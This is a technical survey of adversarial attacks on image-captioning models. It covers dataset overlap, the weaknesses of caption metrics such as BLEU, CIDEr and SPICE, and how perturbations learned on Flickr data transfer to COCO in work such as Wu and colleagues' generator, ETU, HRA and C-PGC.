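Published attacks on captioning have mostly used the standard datasets, especially COCO. Show-and-Fool scored captions on COCO, as did Zhang and colleagues. Li and colleagues used COCO and Flickr8k, and Huang and colleagues used COCO and Flickr30k.

Four papers are too few to estimate frequency reliably, but the pattern matches captioning research in general. *From Show to Tell* (2021), a survey of captioning models, reports that early models usually used Flickr8k and Flickr30k, and that COCO has been the most common dataset since. Because AICAttack optimises each image separately, Flickr8k's value as a source dataset is largely untested.

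The four sets of results do not include captions for nocaps, TextCaps or VizWiz-Captions. These datasets look almost untested for captioning attacks, though they would give a much broader view of transfer than another comparison between COCO and Flickr30k. VizWiz-Captions seems the most valuable addition, because its photographs come from a different source and people took them in a different way.

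### Clean captioning across datasets

Captioning models lose accuracy when the dataset changes, even without an attack. On Flickr30k, the COCO-trained model in *Show, Adapt and Tell* reached only about 70% of the CIDEr score it achieved after further training on Flickr30k.

This difference probably overstates how far apart the photographs are. Further training on Flickr30k teaches a model the wording of its captions as well as the look of its pictures, and both can raise CIDEr. The adapted model was also trained on more data in total. Only the visual difference would weaken a universal perturbation learned from pictures alone, so one can't infer the likely drop in attack success from the drop in clean CIDEr.

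The shared photographs also cast doubt on the 4 BLEU points that Vinyals and colleagues gained by training on Flickr30k instead of Flickr8k. If the Flickr30k training set included most of Flickr8k's test pictures and their captions, the model may have memorised some of those captions. Removing the shared pictures before training would rule this out. Leaked test pictures can't explain the 10-point loss with COCO, because they would have raised the score.

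Such memorisation can be strong in image classification. Ramos and colleagues looked for ImageNet validation pictures with a near-identical copy in the training set. ResNet-50, a standard classifier, was right on 96% of these pictures when both copies had the same label but only 31% when the labels differed, compared with about 80% on the whole validation set. Captions are harder to memorise than labels, so we can't use these figures to estimate how much of the 4 BLEU points came from overlap, but they make it risky to assume that none did.

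Recent models are harder to compare across datasets because their training often includes COCO. BLIP was both pretrained and fine-tuned on it, so a low score on Flickr30k would reflect both the different images and the loss of the advantage BLIP gets from training on COCO. A fair comparison would test two copies of the model on Flickr30k, one fine-tuned on COCO and the other on Flickr30k. Comparing BLIP's scores on the two datasets would also be less reliable because the reference captions differ.

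### Pictures the model has already seen

A model may have seen some of a benchmark's pictures on the web even if nobody deliberately trained it on that benchmark. Ramos and colleagues searched LAION for benchmark pictures using CLIP, which turns each picture into a vector. They counted two pictures as identical if the cosine similarity of their vectors was at least 0.98, and as near-identical if it was between 0.95 and 0.98. By this measure, LAION contained 4.59% of the COCO pictures they checked, 1.81% of Flickr30k and 9.60% of TextCaps's test pictures.

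The true figures could be higher, because Ramos and colleagues chose strict thresholds to avoid false matches. When they tested the method on pictures altered in ways such as rotation, cropping and recolouring, it found only 16% of the matches. Many copies on the web have been at least mildly edited.

Ramos and colleagues tested whether earlier exposure matters by using a version of CLIP trained on LAION to pick the right caption for Flickr30k pictures from among 31,783. For pictures with an identical copy in LAION, the model ranked a correct caption first 45.6% of the time, against 36.0% for pictures without one. For near-identical copies, the figures were 34.9% and 33.1%, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated samples. Exact copies therefore appear to matter, but the evidence for near-identical ones is weaker on this measure. The exact copies may also be popular pictures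 that are easier to describe.

None of this shows whether familiar pictures are easier or harder to attack, but if the measured overlap is roughly right, pictures copied from the web can change an attack's success rate on COCO by less than 5 percentage points. Ramos and colleagues also found near-duplicates within COCO for about 1.4% of the official test pictures and 3% of the 2017 validation pictures, which could give a small advantage to an in-domain control learned on COCO. Deliberate training on COCO is a larger concern because it exposes the victim model to the dataset's usual subjects and wording as well as to individual pictures.

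## How attack success on captions is scored

An attack on a captioning model succeeds if the caption becomes wrong, but having people check thousands of captions is slow and expensive. Researchers usually compare the model's captions before and after the attack with human reference captions, and report how far an automatic score falls. These scores measure resemblance to the references rather than truth, and the same fall can mean different things on different datasets.

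### Five common metrics

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Bleu*, introduced BLEU to score machine translations. It counts *n-grams*, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. Let $p_n$ be the share of n-grams in the generated captions that also occur in the references for the same picture. Then

$$\text{BLEU-}N=b\cdot\exp\Big(\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p_n\Big),\qquad b=\min\big(1,\;e^{\,1-l_S/l_C}\big)$$

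BLEU counts each n-gram at most as often as it occurs in any single reference, so "the the the" gets credit for one "the" if no reference contains more than one. The factor $b$ penalises short captions, which could otherwise score well by using only a few safe words. It compares the total length of the generated captions, $l_C$, with that of the references closest in length, $l_S$. BLEU-4 is zero if no run of four words matches. This often happens with a single caption, so researchers normally pool the counts over the whole test set. Chen and colleagues, who built COCO's caption-scoring server, warn that BLEU performs poorly on individual sentences.

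ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the caption and a reference, even with other words in between. METEOR matches individual words, including synonyms and different forms of a word, and lowers the score if the matches form many short pieces. Both combine *precision*, the share of the caption that matches the reference, with *recall*, the share of the reference that the caption covers.

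Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, gave more weight to n-grams that are rare in the dataset's captions. The weight of n-gram $k$ in sentence $s$ is

$$g_k(s)=\text{tf}_k(s)\cdot\log\frac{|I|}{\text{df}_k}$$

Here $\text{tf}_k(s)$ is how large a share of the sentence's n-grams $k$ makes up, $|I|$ is the number of pictures in the dataset, and $\text{df}_k$ is the number of pictures with $k$ in at least one reference. A word that appears in the references for every picture gets a weight of zero. If $g^n(s)$ is the list of weights for all n-grams of length $n$, the score of caption $c$ against references $s_1,\dots,s_m$ is

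$$\text{CIDEr}(c)=\frac14\sum_{n=1}^{4}\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{g^n(c)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\|g^n(c)\|\,\|g^n(s_j)\|}$$

The fraction is 1 if the two sentences have the same weighted n-grams in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. COCO's server uses a variant called CIDEr-D. It limits credit for repeated phrases, multiplies the score by 10, and penalizes differences in length by multiplying each comparison's score by $e^{-(l_c-l_s)^2/72}$, where $l_c$ and $l_s$ are the caption and reference lengths in words.

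*SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) was designed to compare the content of captions instead of their wording. A parser turns each sentence into a list of objects, attributes and relations. For example, "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" contains the objects "girl" and "court", the attributes "young" and "standing" for the girl and "tennis" for the court, and the relation "on top of". SPICE compares the caption's list with the merged list from all the references and takes the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Synonyms match, but a relation with the wrong object gets no credit.

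### Why equal drops need not mean equal harm

CIDEr's weights normally come from the test dataset's references, so the same mistake can lower the score more on one dataset than on another. Suppose an attack changes "a dog on a beach" to "a cat on a beach", and the only reference is the original sentence. Suppose "a" and "on" appear in the references for nearly every picture, and "beach" for one picture in 50. If "dog" and "cat" each appear for one picture in four, the single-word part of CIDEr falls from 1 to 0.89. If each appears for one picture in 25, it falls to 0.60.

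These frequencies are only an illustration. But dogs appear often in Flickr8k, so an attack that confuses animals could look milder there than on a dataset with few dogs. Taking the weights from one fixed collection of captions would remove this effect.

Scores also depend on the number of reference captions. Chen and colleagues collected one extra human caption for each COCO test picture and scored it as if a model had written it. The extra captions' BLEU-4 score was 0.217 against five references and 0.471 against 40, while their CIDEr-D score rose only from 0.854 to 0.910. With more references, a caption has more chances to match one under BLEU, but it also has more content to cover under SPICE. This probably helps explain why human captions scored only 0.074 when Anderson and colleagues tested SPICE with 40 references.

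Reference length has a smaller effect. If a model trained on COCO writes ten-word captions and the references in another dataset average 11.8 words, as in Flickr8k, the factor $b$ could lower BLEU by up to 16%. The actual loss would be smaller because BLEU uses the reference closest in length to the generated caption.

A completely wrong caption can also score well above zero. Anderson and colleagues give two COCO captions of different pictures, "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" and "A giraffe standing on top of a green field". If the first is the reference and a model writes the second, the BLEU-4 score is 0.42. Stock phrases such as "a man in a" raise the scores of wrong captions, especially in datasets with formulaic captions. CIDEr scores wrong captions lower because it gives common phrases little weight.

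Let $c$ be the clean score and $s$ the score under attack. The *absolute drop* is $c-s$ and the relative drop is $(c-s)/c$. If $f$ is the score of unrelated captions, one can also compute $(c-s)/(c-f)$, the share of the possible fall that the attack achieved. In this constructed example, the choice of measure decides which dataset looks more vulnerable:

| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean BLEU-1 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
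| BLEU-1 under attack | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Absolute drop | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Relative drop | 29% | 32% |
| BLEU-1 of unrelated captions | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Share of the possible fall | 67% | 53% |

The attack lowers the score more on dataset A in absolute terms, but more on dataset B in relative terms. After accounting for the floor, the damage is again greater on A, because the score could fall by at most 0.30 on both datasets and it fell further on A. Researchers can estimate the floor with little extra work by scoring each clean caption against the references for a different picture.

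Even after a large drop, a model's score may be higher than a person's. Under the universal perturbation that Zhang and colleagues learned using CLIP, BLIP still scored 106.60 on CIDEr for COCO. Chen and colleagues scored extra human captions on the same scale and got 85.4. The comparison is rough because the test pictures differ, and it doesn't mean that BLIP under attack describes pictures better than people do. CIDEr rewards typical wording, which BLIP had learned from COCO. The relative drop of about 19% therefore doesn't measure how many captions became false.

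### Paraphrases and changed objects

A second constructed example shows how far wording and truth can come apart. The only reference is "a man in a blue shirt is standing next to a bicycle", and the victim's clean caption is identical to it. Two attacks then produce different captions:

| Caption under attack | Correct? | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a man in a blue shirt is standing next to a horse | No | 0.92 | 0.90 |
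| a man wearing a blue shirt stands beside a bike | Yes | 0.49 | 0 |

BLEU penalizes the harmless paraphrase heavily and the caption that replaces the bicycle with a horse only slightly, so the paraphrase looks like the more successful attack. SPICE does better, but it still doesn't distinguish the two. Counted by hand, the reference contains seven facts: there is a man, a shirt and a bicycle, the shirt is blue, the man is standing, he is in the shirt, and he is next to the bicycle. The horse caption matches five of these. The paraphrase also matches only five, because "wearing" doesn't match "in" and "beside" doesn't match "next to". Both captions therefore score 0.71. More references would help the paraphrase, since one of them might use "wearing" or "beside".

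This is a particular problem when an attack optimises the metric itself. AICAttack keeps the perturbations that lower BLEU, so it could improve its score by pushing the victim model towards unusual but correct wording. Li and colleagues also report ROUGE scores and a combination of the two metrics, but ROUGE also measures shared wording, so the combination doesn't measure meaning.

How reliably a metric scores an attack depends on how wrong the captions become. Anderson and colleagues tested metrics on pairs of captions, using five reference captions per picture. When one caption was correct and the other belonged to a different picture, the metrics matched people's choice of the better caption in 93% to 98% of cases. When both captions were written by captioning models for the same picture, the metrics matched people's choice in only 58% to 68% of cases, and guessing would give about 50%.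 An attack that changes a caption from a tennis player to a woman brushing her teeth resembles the first comparison, but one that changes a single object is probably closer to the second.

Scores for single captions are also much less reliable than averages. On Flickr8k, the rank correlation with people's ratings of individual captions was 0.45 for SPICE, 0.44 for CIDEr and 0.14 for BLEU-4, compared with 0.73 between different people's ratings. When scores were averaged for each entry in a 2015 COCO competition, the correlation with people's ratings of correctness was 0.89 for SPICE, 0.81 for CIDEr and 0.58 for BLEU-4. A drop in average CIDEr over thousands of pictures is therefore better evidence of a successful attack than CIDEr-based judgments of individual pictures.

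### Attack success rates

An attack success rate counts each caption as either a success or a failure. For a targeted attack, success can mean an exact match with the target caption or only the presence of certain keywords. When Chen and colleagues tested Show-and-Fool with three keywords, the 4% of captions that failed still contained an average of 1.1 to 1.6 of the keywords, depending on the attack's settings.

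Keywords can also make an attack look more successful than it is. If the target word is "man", many captions on Flickr30k would contain it without any attack, because the dataset focuses on people. Show-and-Fool drew its keywords from the caption of another randomly chosen image, which doesn't rule this out. Researchers should report how often the keyword already appears in captions of unaltered images.

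For an untargeted attack, one can count a caption as a failure if its similarity to the references falls below a threshold. Suppose that 10% of clean captions are already below the threshold on one dataset and 30% on another, and that the attack pushes 40% of the remaining captions below it on each. The measured success rates would be 46% and 58%, even though the attack was equally effective. Counting only pictures whose clean captions pass the threshold gives 40% for both. A suitable threshold also depends on the number of references, because a BLEU score of 0.3 can be good with five references and poor with 40.

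The most direct way to score an attack is to ask a person or a language model whether the caption is true of the picture. This catches a caption that confuses a bicycle with a horse, and it accepts any correct wording. It also makes results on different datasets easier to compare, because it doesn't depend on the reference captions. However, it needs a clear rule for captions that are vague or only partly wrong, such as one that gets only the colour of a shirt wrong.

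### Long captions and automatic judges

Current multimodal models often write a paragraph where older models wrote one sentence, which can make CIDEr-D useless. For a correct 40-word description and a ten-word reference, the length penalty multiplies the score by about 0.000004. The clean score is then practically zero, so no attack can meaningfully lower it. Asking the model for one short sentence avoids the problem, but it tests the model on a different task from the one most users give it.

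Longer references don't solve it either. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CapArena*, collected more than 6,000 human comparisons between detailed captions of the same picture, and each picture had a long human description as its reference. They then checked how often each metric agreed with people on which caption was better, or that the two were equally good, and whether it ranked the captioning models in the same order:

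| Method | Agreement on pairs of captions | Rank correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.325 | −0.574 |
| CIDEr | 0.384 | −0.279 |
| SPICE | 0.417 | 0.275 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.474 | 0.424 |
| METEOR | 0.576 | 0.785 |
| Choosing the longer caption | 0.585 | 0.710 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.628 | 0.930 |
| Another person | 0.683 | not applicable |

CLIPScore uses CLIP to compare the caption with the picture and needs no reference captions. On pairs of captions, every traditional metric did worse than choosing the longer one. GPT-4o, a multimodal model from OpenAI, agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with each other. It did worse when the two captioning models were similar in quality, agreeing with people 55.7% of the time, while people agreed with each other 62%.

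These comparisons were about overall quality, which includes how much detail a caption gives. *VELA* (Matsuda, Wada and colleagues, 2025) also collected human ratings of relevance, meaning whether the objects, attributes and relations in a caption were right, which is closer to the harm an attack does. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the rank correlation with these ratings on two test sets was 2 and −10 for BLEU, 7 and −3 for CIDEr, and about 37 on both for GPT-4o without references. Individual people reached 47 and 53.

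GPT-4o also overrated a caption that included a bench and two parked cars that weren't in the picture. It gave the caption 0.9 out of 1 for relevance, while people gave it 0.47. A judge this lenient would miss many successful attacks, because attacks typically add objects to the caption that aren't in the image. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may be stricter, but researchers would need to check this on captions from real attacks.

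Matsuda and colleagues propose VELA, a metric that combines a small language model with an encoder that compares the caption with the picture. It reached 40 and 52 on relevance and took about 0.26 seconds per caption, compared with 1.9 for GPT-4o. Scoring a clean caption and an attacked one for each of 5,000 pictures would therefore take about 43 minutes with VELA and more than five hours with GPT-4o. But VELA was trained on ratings from the same collection, which gives it an advantage over GPT-4o. It also needs detailed human references and tends to miss important objects that take up little of the picture.

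*BEiTScore* (2026) presents a reference-free metric that, on nearly every benchmark, agreed with people better than larger judges based on language models did. According to the paper, however, these benchmarks mostly test whether a short caption matches the whole picture, so a high score is weak evidence that a metric can detect one changed object. *ITIScore* (2026) rates a caption by going from picture to text and back to a picture, but the paper still describes the agreement between multimodal judges and people as insufficient.

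The perturbation may also fool any metric that takes the picture as input. CLIPScore is especially vulnerable if the attacker used CLIP as the surrogate model. If CLIP also matches the altered picture to "horse", a caption that falsely mentions a horse will get a high score. Researchers should always compute the metric on the clean picture, even if the victim model captioned the altered one.

### A minimum report

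Results can be compared across datasets only if a paper reports the clean and attacked scores, the number of reference captions, and the source of CIDEr's weights. With both scores, readers can check the relative drop and calculate the absolute drop. Without the clean score, they can't tell whether the attack was strong or the victim model was already captioning badly.

It also needs a *random-noise control*, in which the victim model captions the same pictures with random changes of the same size. For a budget of 12/255, this could mean adding or subtracting 12 at random from each colour value. Suppose the clean score is 120, the score with noise is 114 and the score under attack is 90. The relative drop is 25%, but random noise alone accounts for 5 percentage points of it. For an attack on a few patches, the control should use random colours in the same number of patches. The closest comparison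 in the AICAttack experiments is an attack on randomly chosen pixels, but it appears to optimise their colours, so it tests the choice of pixels and not the effect of noise.

At least one measure should assess meaning. SPICE takes little enough compute to run on every short caption, and a language model can judge long ones, but people should check a random sample of both. With 200 captions, the share that people judge false has a margin of error of at most about 7 percentage points, which is small enough to show whether a drop in CIDEr reflects false captions or only different wording.

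Every score drop and success rate needs a confidence interval. Show-and-Fool succeeded in 97.1% of cases with one keyword and 97.5% with two, but with 1,000 pictures each figure has a margin of about 1 point, so the difference could be chance. For BLEU or CIDEr, researchers can randomly draw as many pictures as the test set contains, with replacement, recalculate the clean, noise and attacked scores, and repeat this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting drops is the confidence interval. It only accounts for chance in which pictures were in the test set. A universal perturbation or a generator also needs several training runs, because one lucky run can change the captions of every picture.

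## Perturbations learned on one captioning dataset and used on another

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Transferable Perturbations for Image Captioning*, trained a perturbation generator on Flickr8k and used it against captioning models on Flickr8k, Flickr30k and COCO. Later researchers applied universal perturbations and patches learned on Flickr photographs to COCO. The attacks still lowered caption scores or forced chosen words on the new dataset, though sometimes only slightly. None of these experiments includes an in-domain control, so it is hard to tell how much the change of dataset weakened the attacks.

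### A generator trained on Flickr8k

Wu and colleagues limit the generator's perturbation for each picture to 16/255 per colour value, add it to the picture and give the result to a Show, Attend and Tell model trained on Flickr8k. They then adjust the generator to lower the sum of three losses:

$$L=L_{\text{feature}}+1.5\,L_{\text{match}}+2\,L_{\text{language}}$$

The first loss compares what the model's encoder produces for the clean picture, $F$, with what it produces for the adversarial image, $F'$:

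$$L_{\text{feature}}=\frac{F\cdot F'}{\|F\|\,\|F'\|}$$

This is the cosine similarity of the two sets of numbers. Lowering it gives the decoder misleading information before it has written a word.

$L_{\text{match}}$ uses two extra networks that Wu and colleagues trained beforehand on pictures with their correct captions. One network turns pictures into vectors and the other turns captions into vectors, so that the vectors for a picture and its own caption are close together. The loss is high when the words of the true caption match regions of the picture and the whole caption matches the whole picture. Lowering it pushes the adversarial image away from its true caption.

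$L_{\text{language}}$ works on the decoder's output. It is the negative of the usual training loss, so lowering it makes the human caption improbable.

Wu and colleagues trained the generator on Flickr8k's 6,000 training pictures, each with five captions. They first tested it on Flickr8k's test pictures, with the same captioning model that had guided its training. They then tested the same generator, unchanged, on Flickr30k and COCO, each time with a Show, Attend and Tell model trained on that dataset.

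| | Flickr8k | Flickr30k | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr, clean | 0.559 | 0.472 | 1.021 |
| CIDEr, under attack | 0.256 | 0.224 | 0.535 |
| Relative drop in CIDEr | 54% | 53% | 48% |
| BLEU-4, clean | 0.225 | 0.228 | 0.324 |
| BLEU-4, under attack | 0.138 | 0.167 | 0.190 |
| Relative drop in BLEU-4 | 39% | 27% | 41% |
| SPICE, clean | 0.155 | 0.139 | 0.191 |
| SPICE, under attack | 0.088 | 0.094 | 0.109 |
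| Relative drop in SPICE | 43% | 32% | 43% |

For COCO, the relative drops in CIDEr and BLEU-4 are

$$\frac{1.021-0.535}{1.021}=0.476\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.324-0.190}{0.324}=0.414$$

For Flickr8k, the same calculation gives $0.303/0.559=0.542$ for CIDEr and $0.087/0.225=0.387$ for BLEU-4. COCO therefore looks like the least damaged of the three datasets by CIDEr and the most damaged by BLEU-4. A reader would conclude from CIDEr alone that the attack weakens as it moves away from Flickr8k, but from BLEU-4 alone that COCO is easier to attack than the dataset the generator learned on.

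Wu and colleagues report nine scores, and the relative drop is smallest for Flickr30k on all of them except CIDEr. This is surprising if similarity between datasets helps an attack, because Flickr30k is much closer to Flickr8k than COCO is. If Flickr30k's usual test set contains about 190 of the generator's training pictures, as the earlier estimate suggests, that should have helped the attack there too.

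CIDEr and BLEU-4 disagree partly because their lowest possible scores differ. Wu and colleagues repeated the COCO test at several budgets, and at 32/255 CIDEr fell to 0.104 and BLEU-4 to 0.064, which are close to the lowest scores the captions can get. Relative to those values, the attack at 16/255 achieved 53% of the possible fall in CIDEr and 52% in BLEU-4, so the two metrics nearly agree on COCO. The same correction cannot be made for Flickr8k and Flickr30k because there are no such tests for them.

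The difference between 54% and 53% is also too small to interpret. Wu and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and the usual Flickr8k and Flickr30k test sets have only 1,000 pictures each.

### Two changes at once

When Wu and colleagues moved from Flickr8k to COCO, they changed both the test images and the victim model's training dataset, so their result does not separate transfer to new images from transfer to a new victim model.

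Writing the victim's training dataset after a semicolon makes the missing experiments easier to see. Wu and colleagues measured

$$A(\text{8k}\to\text{8k};\,\text{8k})\qquad\text{and}\qquad A(\text{8k}\to\text{COCO};\,\text{COCO})$$

Testing the Flickr8k-trained victim on COCO pictures, $A(\text{8k}\to\text{COCO};\,\text{8k})$, would change only the pictures, while testing the COCO-trained victim on Flickr8k pictures would change only the victim. Wu and colleagues could have run both tests with the models they already had, although the clean scores would differ and would need to be reported with the results.

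Neither test would measure the dataset transfer gap, which requires a second generator trained on COCO's training pictures. That generator should still be trained using the Flickr8k-trained captioning model. If it were trained using the COCO-trained model, it would have direct access to the victim model, and the control's results would reflect that access as well as the change of pictures.

The three victim models may also have been more alike than their training datasets suggest. Encoders in models of this kind usually start from a network trained on ImageNet. If all three victims kept the same encoder without further training, they would differ only in their decoders, and a perturbation would distort the encoder's output identically for each. Good transfer would then be less surprising, and an attacker should expect less transfer to a model with a different encoder.

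Wu and colleagues also tested five victims with other designs, two of them built on transformers, all trained on COCO and scored on COCO pictures. The relative drop in CIDEr was 33% to 43%, compared with 48% for Show, Attend and Tell. Since the source and test datasets were the same throughout, this difference of 5 to 14 percentage points comes from the victims. It is similar to or larger than the fall of 7 points in CIDEr between Flickr8k and COCO. The researchers also tried Tencent's commercial captioning service, which writes in Chinese. In the one example they show, its caption changed from a puppy on the grass to a man on a path in the woods.

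### Was it the perturbation or just noise?

Wu and colleagues ran a random-noise control on COCO against Topdown, an attention-based captioning model. Random noise lowered CIDEr from 1.172 to 1.155, a relative drop of 1.5%, while the generator, with the same budget, lowered it to 0.735, a drop of 37%.

The noise changed the images somewhat less than the attack did. Wu and colleagues report overall distortion on a logarithmic scale, and their figures imply that the generator's average squared change to a pixel was about 1.6 times that of the noise. Noise with the same average squared change would probably cause a drop slightly larger than 1.5%, but it is very unlikely to cause one of 37%.

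The same test included attacks that optimise each picture separately:

| Attack on the Topdown victim, COCO pictures | CIDEr | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.172 | – |
| Random noise | 1.155 | 1% |
| Iterative gradient attack | 0.942 | 20% |
| Show-and-Fool | 0.887 | 24% |
| Single-step gradient attack | 0.878 | 25% |
| Generator trained on Flickr8k | 0.735 | 37% |

Wu and colleagues describe the older attacks as only slightly better than noise, but the attacks did more than ten times as much damage as noise. When tested on another model, a generator trained only on Flickr8k did better on COCO pictures than attacks computed on those pictures. Wu and colleagues suggest that an attack on a single picture fits the surrogate too closely, while a generator trained on thousands of pictures has to learn patterns that work more widely. However, the comparison probably understates what Show-and-Fool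 can do, because it was made for targeted attacks and its usual form doesn't have a fixed budget.

### How budget and loss affect the result

The attack's effect on COCO depends heavily on the budget. The relative drop in CIDEr was 9% at 8/255, 22% at 12/255, 48% at 16/255 and 63% at 20/255. Raising the budget by a third, from 12/255 to 16/255, more than doubled the drop. Comparing an attack on one dataset at 12/255 with an attack on another at 16/255 would therefore mostly measure the difference in budgets.

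Wu and colleagues also trained generators on Flickr8k with only one of the three losses and tested them on Flickr30k. The encoder loss, which uses only pictures, lowered CIDEr from 0.472 to 0.350, a relative drop of 26%. The drop was much larger for the two losses that use captions, at 42% for the matching loss and 43% for the language loss. All three losses together lowered CIDEr by 53%.

These results don't establish that captions help an attack transfer from one dataset to another. The three generators may have differed just as much on Flickr8k, but Wu and colleagues don't report that comparison. The generators' BLEU-4 scores are also nearly the same, at 0.169, 0.172 and 0.171.

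Wu and colleagues weakened the attack by randomly resizing and padding the COCO pictures before captioning, which reduced the relative drop in CIDEr from 48% to 29%. Training the victim model on attacked pictures reduced the drop to 11%, while blurring helped little. The resizing result matters outside the laboratory because websites and messaging services routinely resize uploaded pictures.

### Universal perturbations from Flickr30k to COCO

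A universal perturbation can't adapt to the picture, so one might expect it to lose more when the dataset changes. Zhang, Huang and Bai (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Pre-trained Models*, tested this kind of transfer with an attack called ETU. They learned one perturbation on Flickr30k with CLIP as the surrogate, then added it to COCO pictures that BLIP had to caption. At a budget of 12/255, CIDEr fell from 131.4 to 114.8, a relative drop of 13%. (These scores are on a scale 100 times larger than the one Wu and colleagues use.)

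ETU learns a perturbation that pushes the encoder's representation of a picture away from those of the clean picture and its captions. During learning, it also cuts random pieces out of the perturbation, enlarges each one to the size of the whole picture, and makes the enlarged pieces harmful too. Making each part work separately is meant to make the perturbation depend less on the surrogate. To vary the training pictures, ETU blends two crops of the same photograph and mixes in a little of another photograph.

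A simpler version that compared only pictures lowered CIDEr to 122.3, and adding captions lowered it further, to 118.1. This agrees with the result for the generator trained on Flickr8k, although here too the two versions might rank in the same order if the dataset stayed the same.

Unusually, Zhang, Huang and Bai (2024) used the datasets' test sets for both learning and testing perturbations. This does little harm in the captioning experiment, because the perturbation was learned on Flickr30k and tested on COCO. But an in-domain control would then learn and test on the same pictures, so it would have to learn from COCO's training pictures instead. It should use only 1,000 of them, to match the size of the usual Flickr30k test set.

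The same three researchers returned to this test in January 2026 with HRA, the attack that lowered BLIP's CIDEr score by about 19% with CLIP as the surrogate. Attacks that follow the gradient can overfit to the surrogate, producing a perturbation that works on little else. To prevent this, HRA adds the previous gradient and an estimate of the gradients over the next few steps to the current gradient at each step.

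Zhang and colleagues compared HRA with five other attacks, all learned on Flickr30k at 12/255 and tested on BLIP with COCO. The clean CIDEr score was 131.38 throughout.

| Attack | CIDEr, CLIP surrogate | Relative drop | CIDEr, ALBEF surrogate | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvCLIP | 127.14 | 3% | 121.79 | 7% |
| SGA | 120.47 | 8% | 112.28 | 15% |
| FD-UAP | 119.63 | 9% | 113.26 | 14% |
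| C-PGC | 117.33 | 11% | 112.69 | 14% |
| ETU | 114.81 | 13% | 109.34 | 17% |
| HRA | 106.60 | 19% | 108.19 | 18% |

Five of the six attacks did more damage with ALBEF as the surrogate. The exception is HRA, whose large lead over ETU with CLIP almost disappears with ALBEF. ETU then lowers SPICE slightly more, to 20.11 against 20.15 for HRA. Even when the transfer is always from Flickr30k to COCO, the relative drop ranges from 3% to 19% depending on the attack and the surrogate, so a single number would hide this variation.

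The drops are smaller than the 48% that the Flickr8k generator achieved on COCO, but most of that difference may come from the perturbation budget. At 12/255, the generator's relative drop was 22%, close to HRA's 19%. Even that comparison favours the generator, because it was trained against a model of the same design as the victim, while HRA's perturbations were transferred from CLIP or ALBEF to BLIP.

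### Why the loss can't be divided among its causes

Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker captioning results to the combined changes in data, model and task. The task could matter because retrieval depends on the overall match between a picture and a sentence, while captioning needs finer details. But the experiment used only one source dataset, one test dataset and one victim model, so it can't separate the effects of the three changes.

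The loss itself is hard to measure. Zhang and colleagues evaluate attacks on retrieval by how often they turn a correct first choice into a wrong one, and attacks on captioning by the fall in average scores. So a 19% relative drop in CIDEr doesn't necessarily indicate a weaker attack than a 40% success rate in retrieval.

HRA also had an advantage in retrieval, where it normally changes one word of the text as well as the picture. A captioning model receives no text that the attacker could change. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of the changed word on Flickr30k, with CLIP as the surrogate and ALBEF as the victim. When the model had to find the right caption for a picture, HRA succeeded in 41% of cases with the changed word and 20% without it. Some of the apparent loss in captioning may therefore come from the lack of a changed word.

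The surrogate and victim models may take images of different sizes. CLIP takes images of 224 by 224 pixels and ALBEF takes 384 by 384, so Zhang and colleagues resize each perturbation to fit. Resizing affected Wu and colleagues' attack, which suggests it could matter here too, though in their case the resizing was random and the attacker couldn't plan for it. HRA did at least as well with CLIP as the surrogate as with ALBEF, so resizing can't have hurt it badly.

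An in-domain control would isolate the effect of the source dataset, and using BLIP as the surrogate would isolate the effect of the model. To isolate the effect of the task, one could attack BLIP with the same image perturbation in both retrieval and captioning, leave the text unchanged, and have people judge whether both kinds of output are correct.

### One attack with two very different scores

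C-PGC, one of the attacks that Zhang and colleagues reran, appears to provide a control for the source dataset. *One Perturbation is Enough* (Fang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) introduced the attack and tested it on BLIP with COCO pictures. Its generator learns to turn a fixed set of random numbers into a single universal perturbation, which moves pictures towards captions that fit them badly and away from their own.

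With ALBEF as the surrogate and a budget of 12/255, the two teams got very different results:

| | Clean CIDEr | CIDEr under C-PGC | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 133.3 | 92.5 | 31% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 131.38 | 112.69 | 14% |

Zhang and colleagues learned the perturbation on Flickr30k. Fang and colleagues don't name the source dataset for their captioning result. They used 30,000 training pictures from each of Flickr30k and COCO in their retrieval tests, and COCO would be a natural choice for a captioning test on COCO. If they used COCO, their 31% could serve as the in-domain control, and the dataset transfer gap would be about 16 percentage points.

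The retrieval results make that reading doubtful. Both teams also tested C-PGC with Flickr30k as both source and test dataset, ALBEF as the surrogate and TCL, another model that matches pictures with text, as the victim. On the task of finding the right caption, Fang and colleagues report an attack success rate of 62% and Zhang and colleagues 44%, even though neither test involved a change of dataset. Their results for ETU in the same test are much closer, at 30% and 33%. Something in how Zhang and colleagues reran C-PGC probably made it weaker, whatever the source dataset was.

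In Fang and colleagues' own retrieval tests on COCO, the ALBEF perturbation learned on Flickr30k hurt BLIP's performance more than the one learned on COCO, which supports the same conclusion. Captioning could behave differently, but a 16-point loss from the same change of dataset would be surprising.

The number of training pictures is one possible explanation. If Zhang and colleagues kept their earlier practice of training on the test set, C-PGC would have had about 1,000 Flickr30k pictures instead of 30,000. This could hurt C-PGC more than ETU, because C-PGC trains a generator with many parameters, while ETU adjusts only the perturbation. The clean scores also differ by about 2 points, so the teams may have used slightly different versions of BLIP or different caption settings.

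In the 2026 paper's retrieval results for Flickr30k, the 14 success rates for SGA with ALBEF as the surrogate are identical to those in the 2024 paper for a variant of ETU. One of the two labels is probably wrong. This doesn't affect the C-PGC scores directly, but it is another reason the comparison attacks are a weak basis for estimating a gap.

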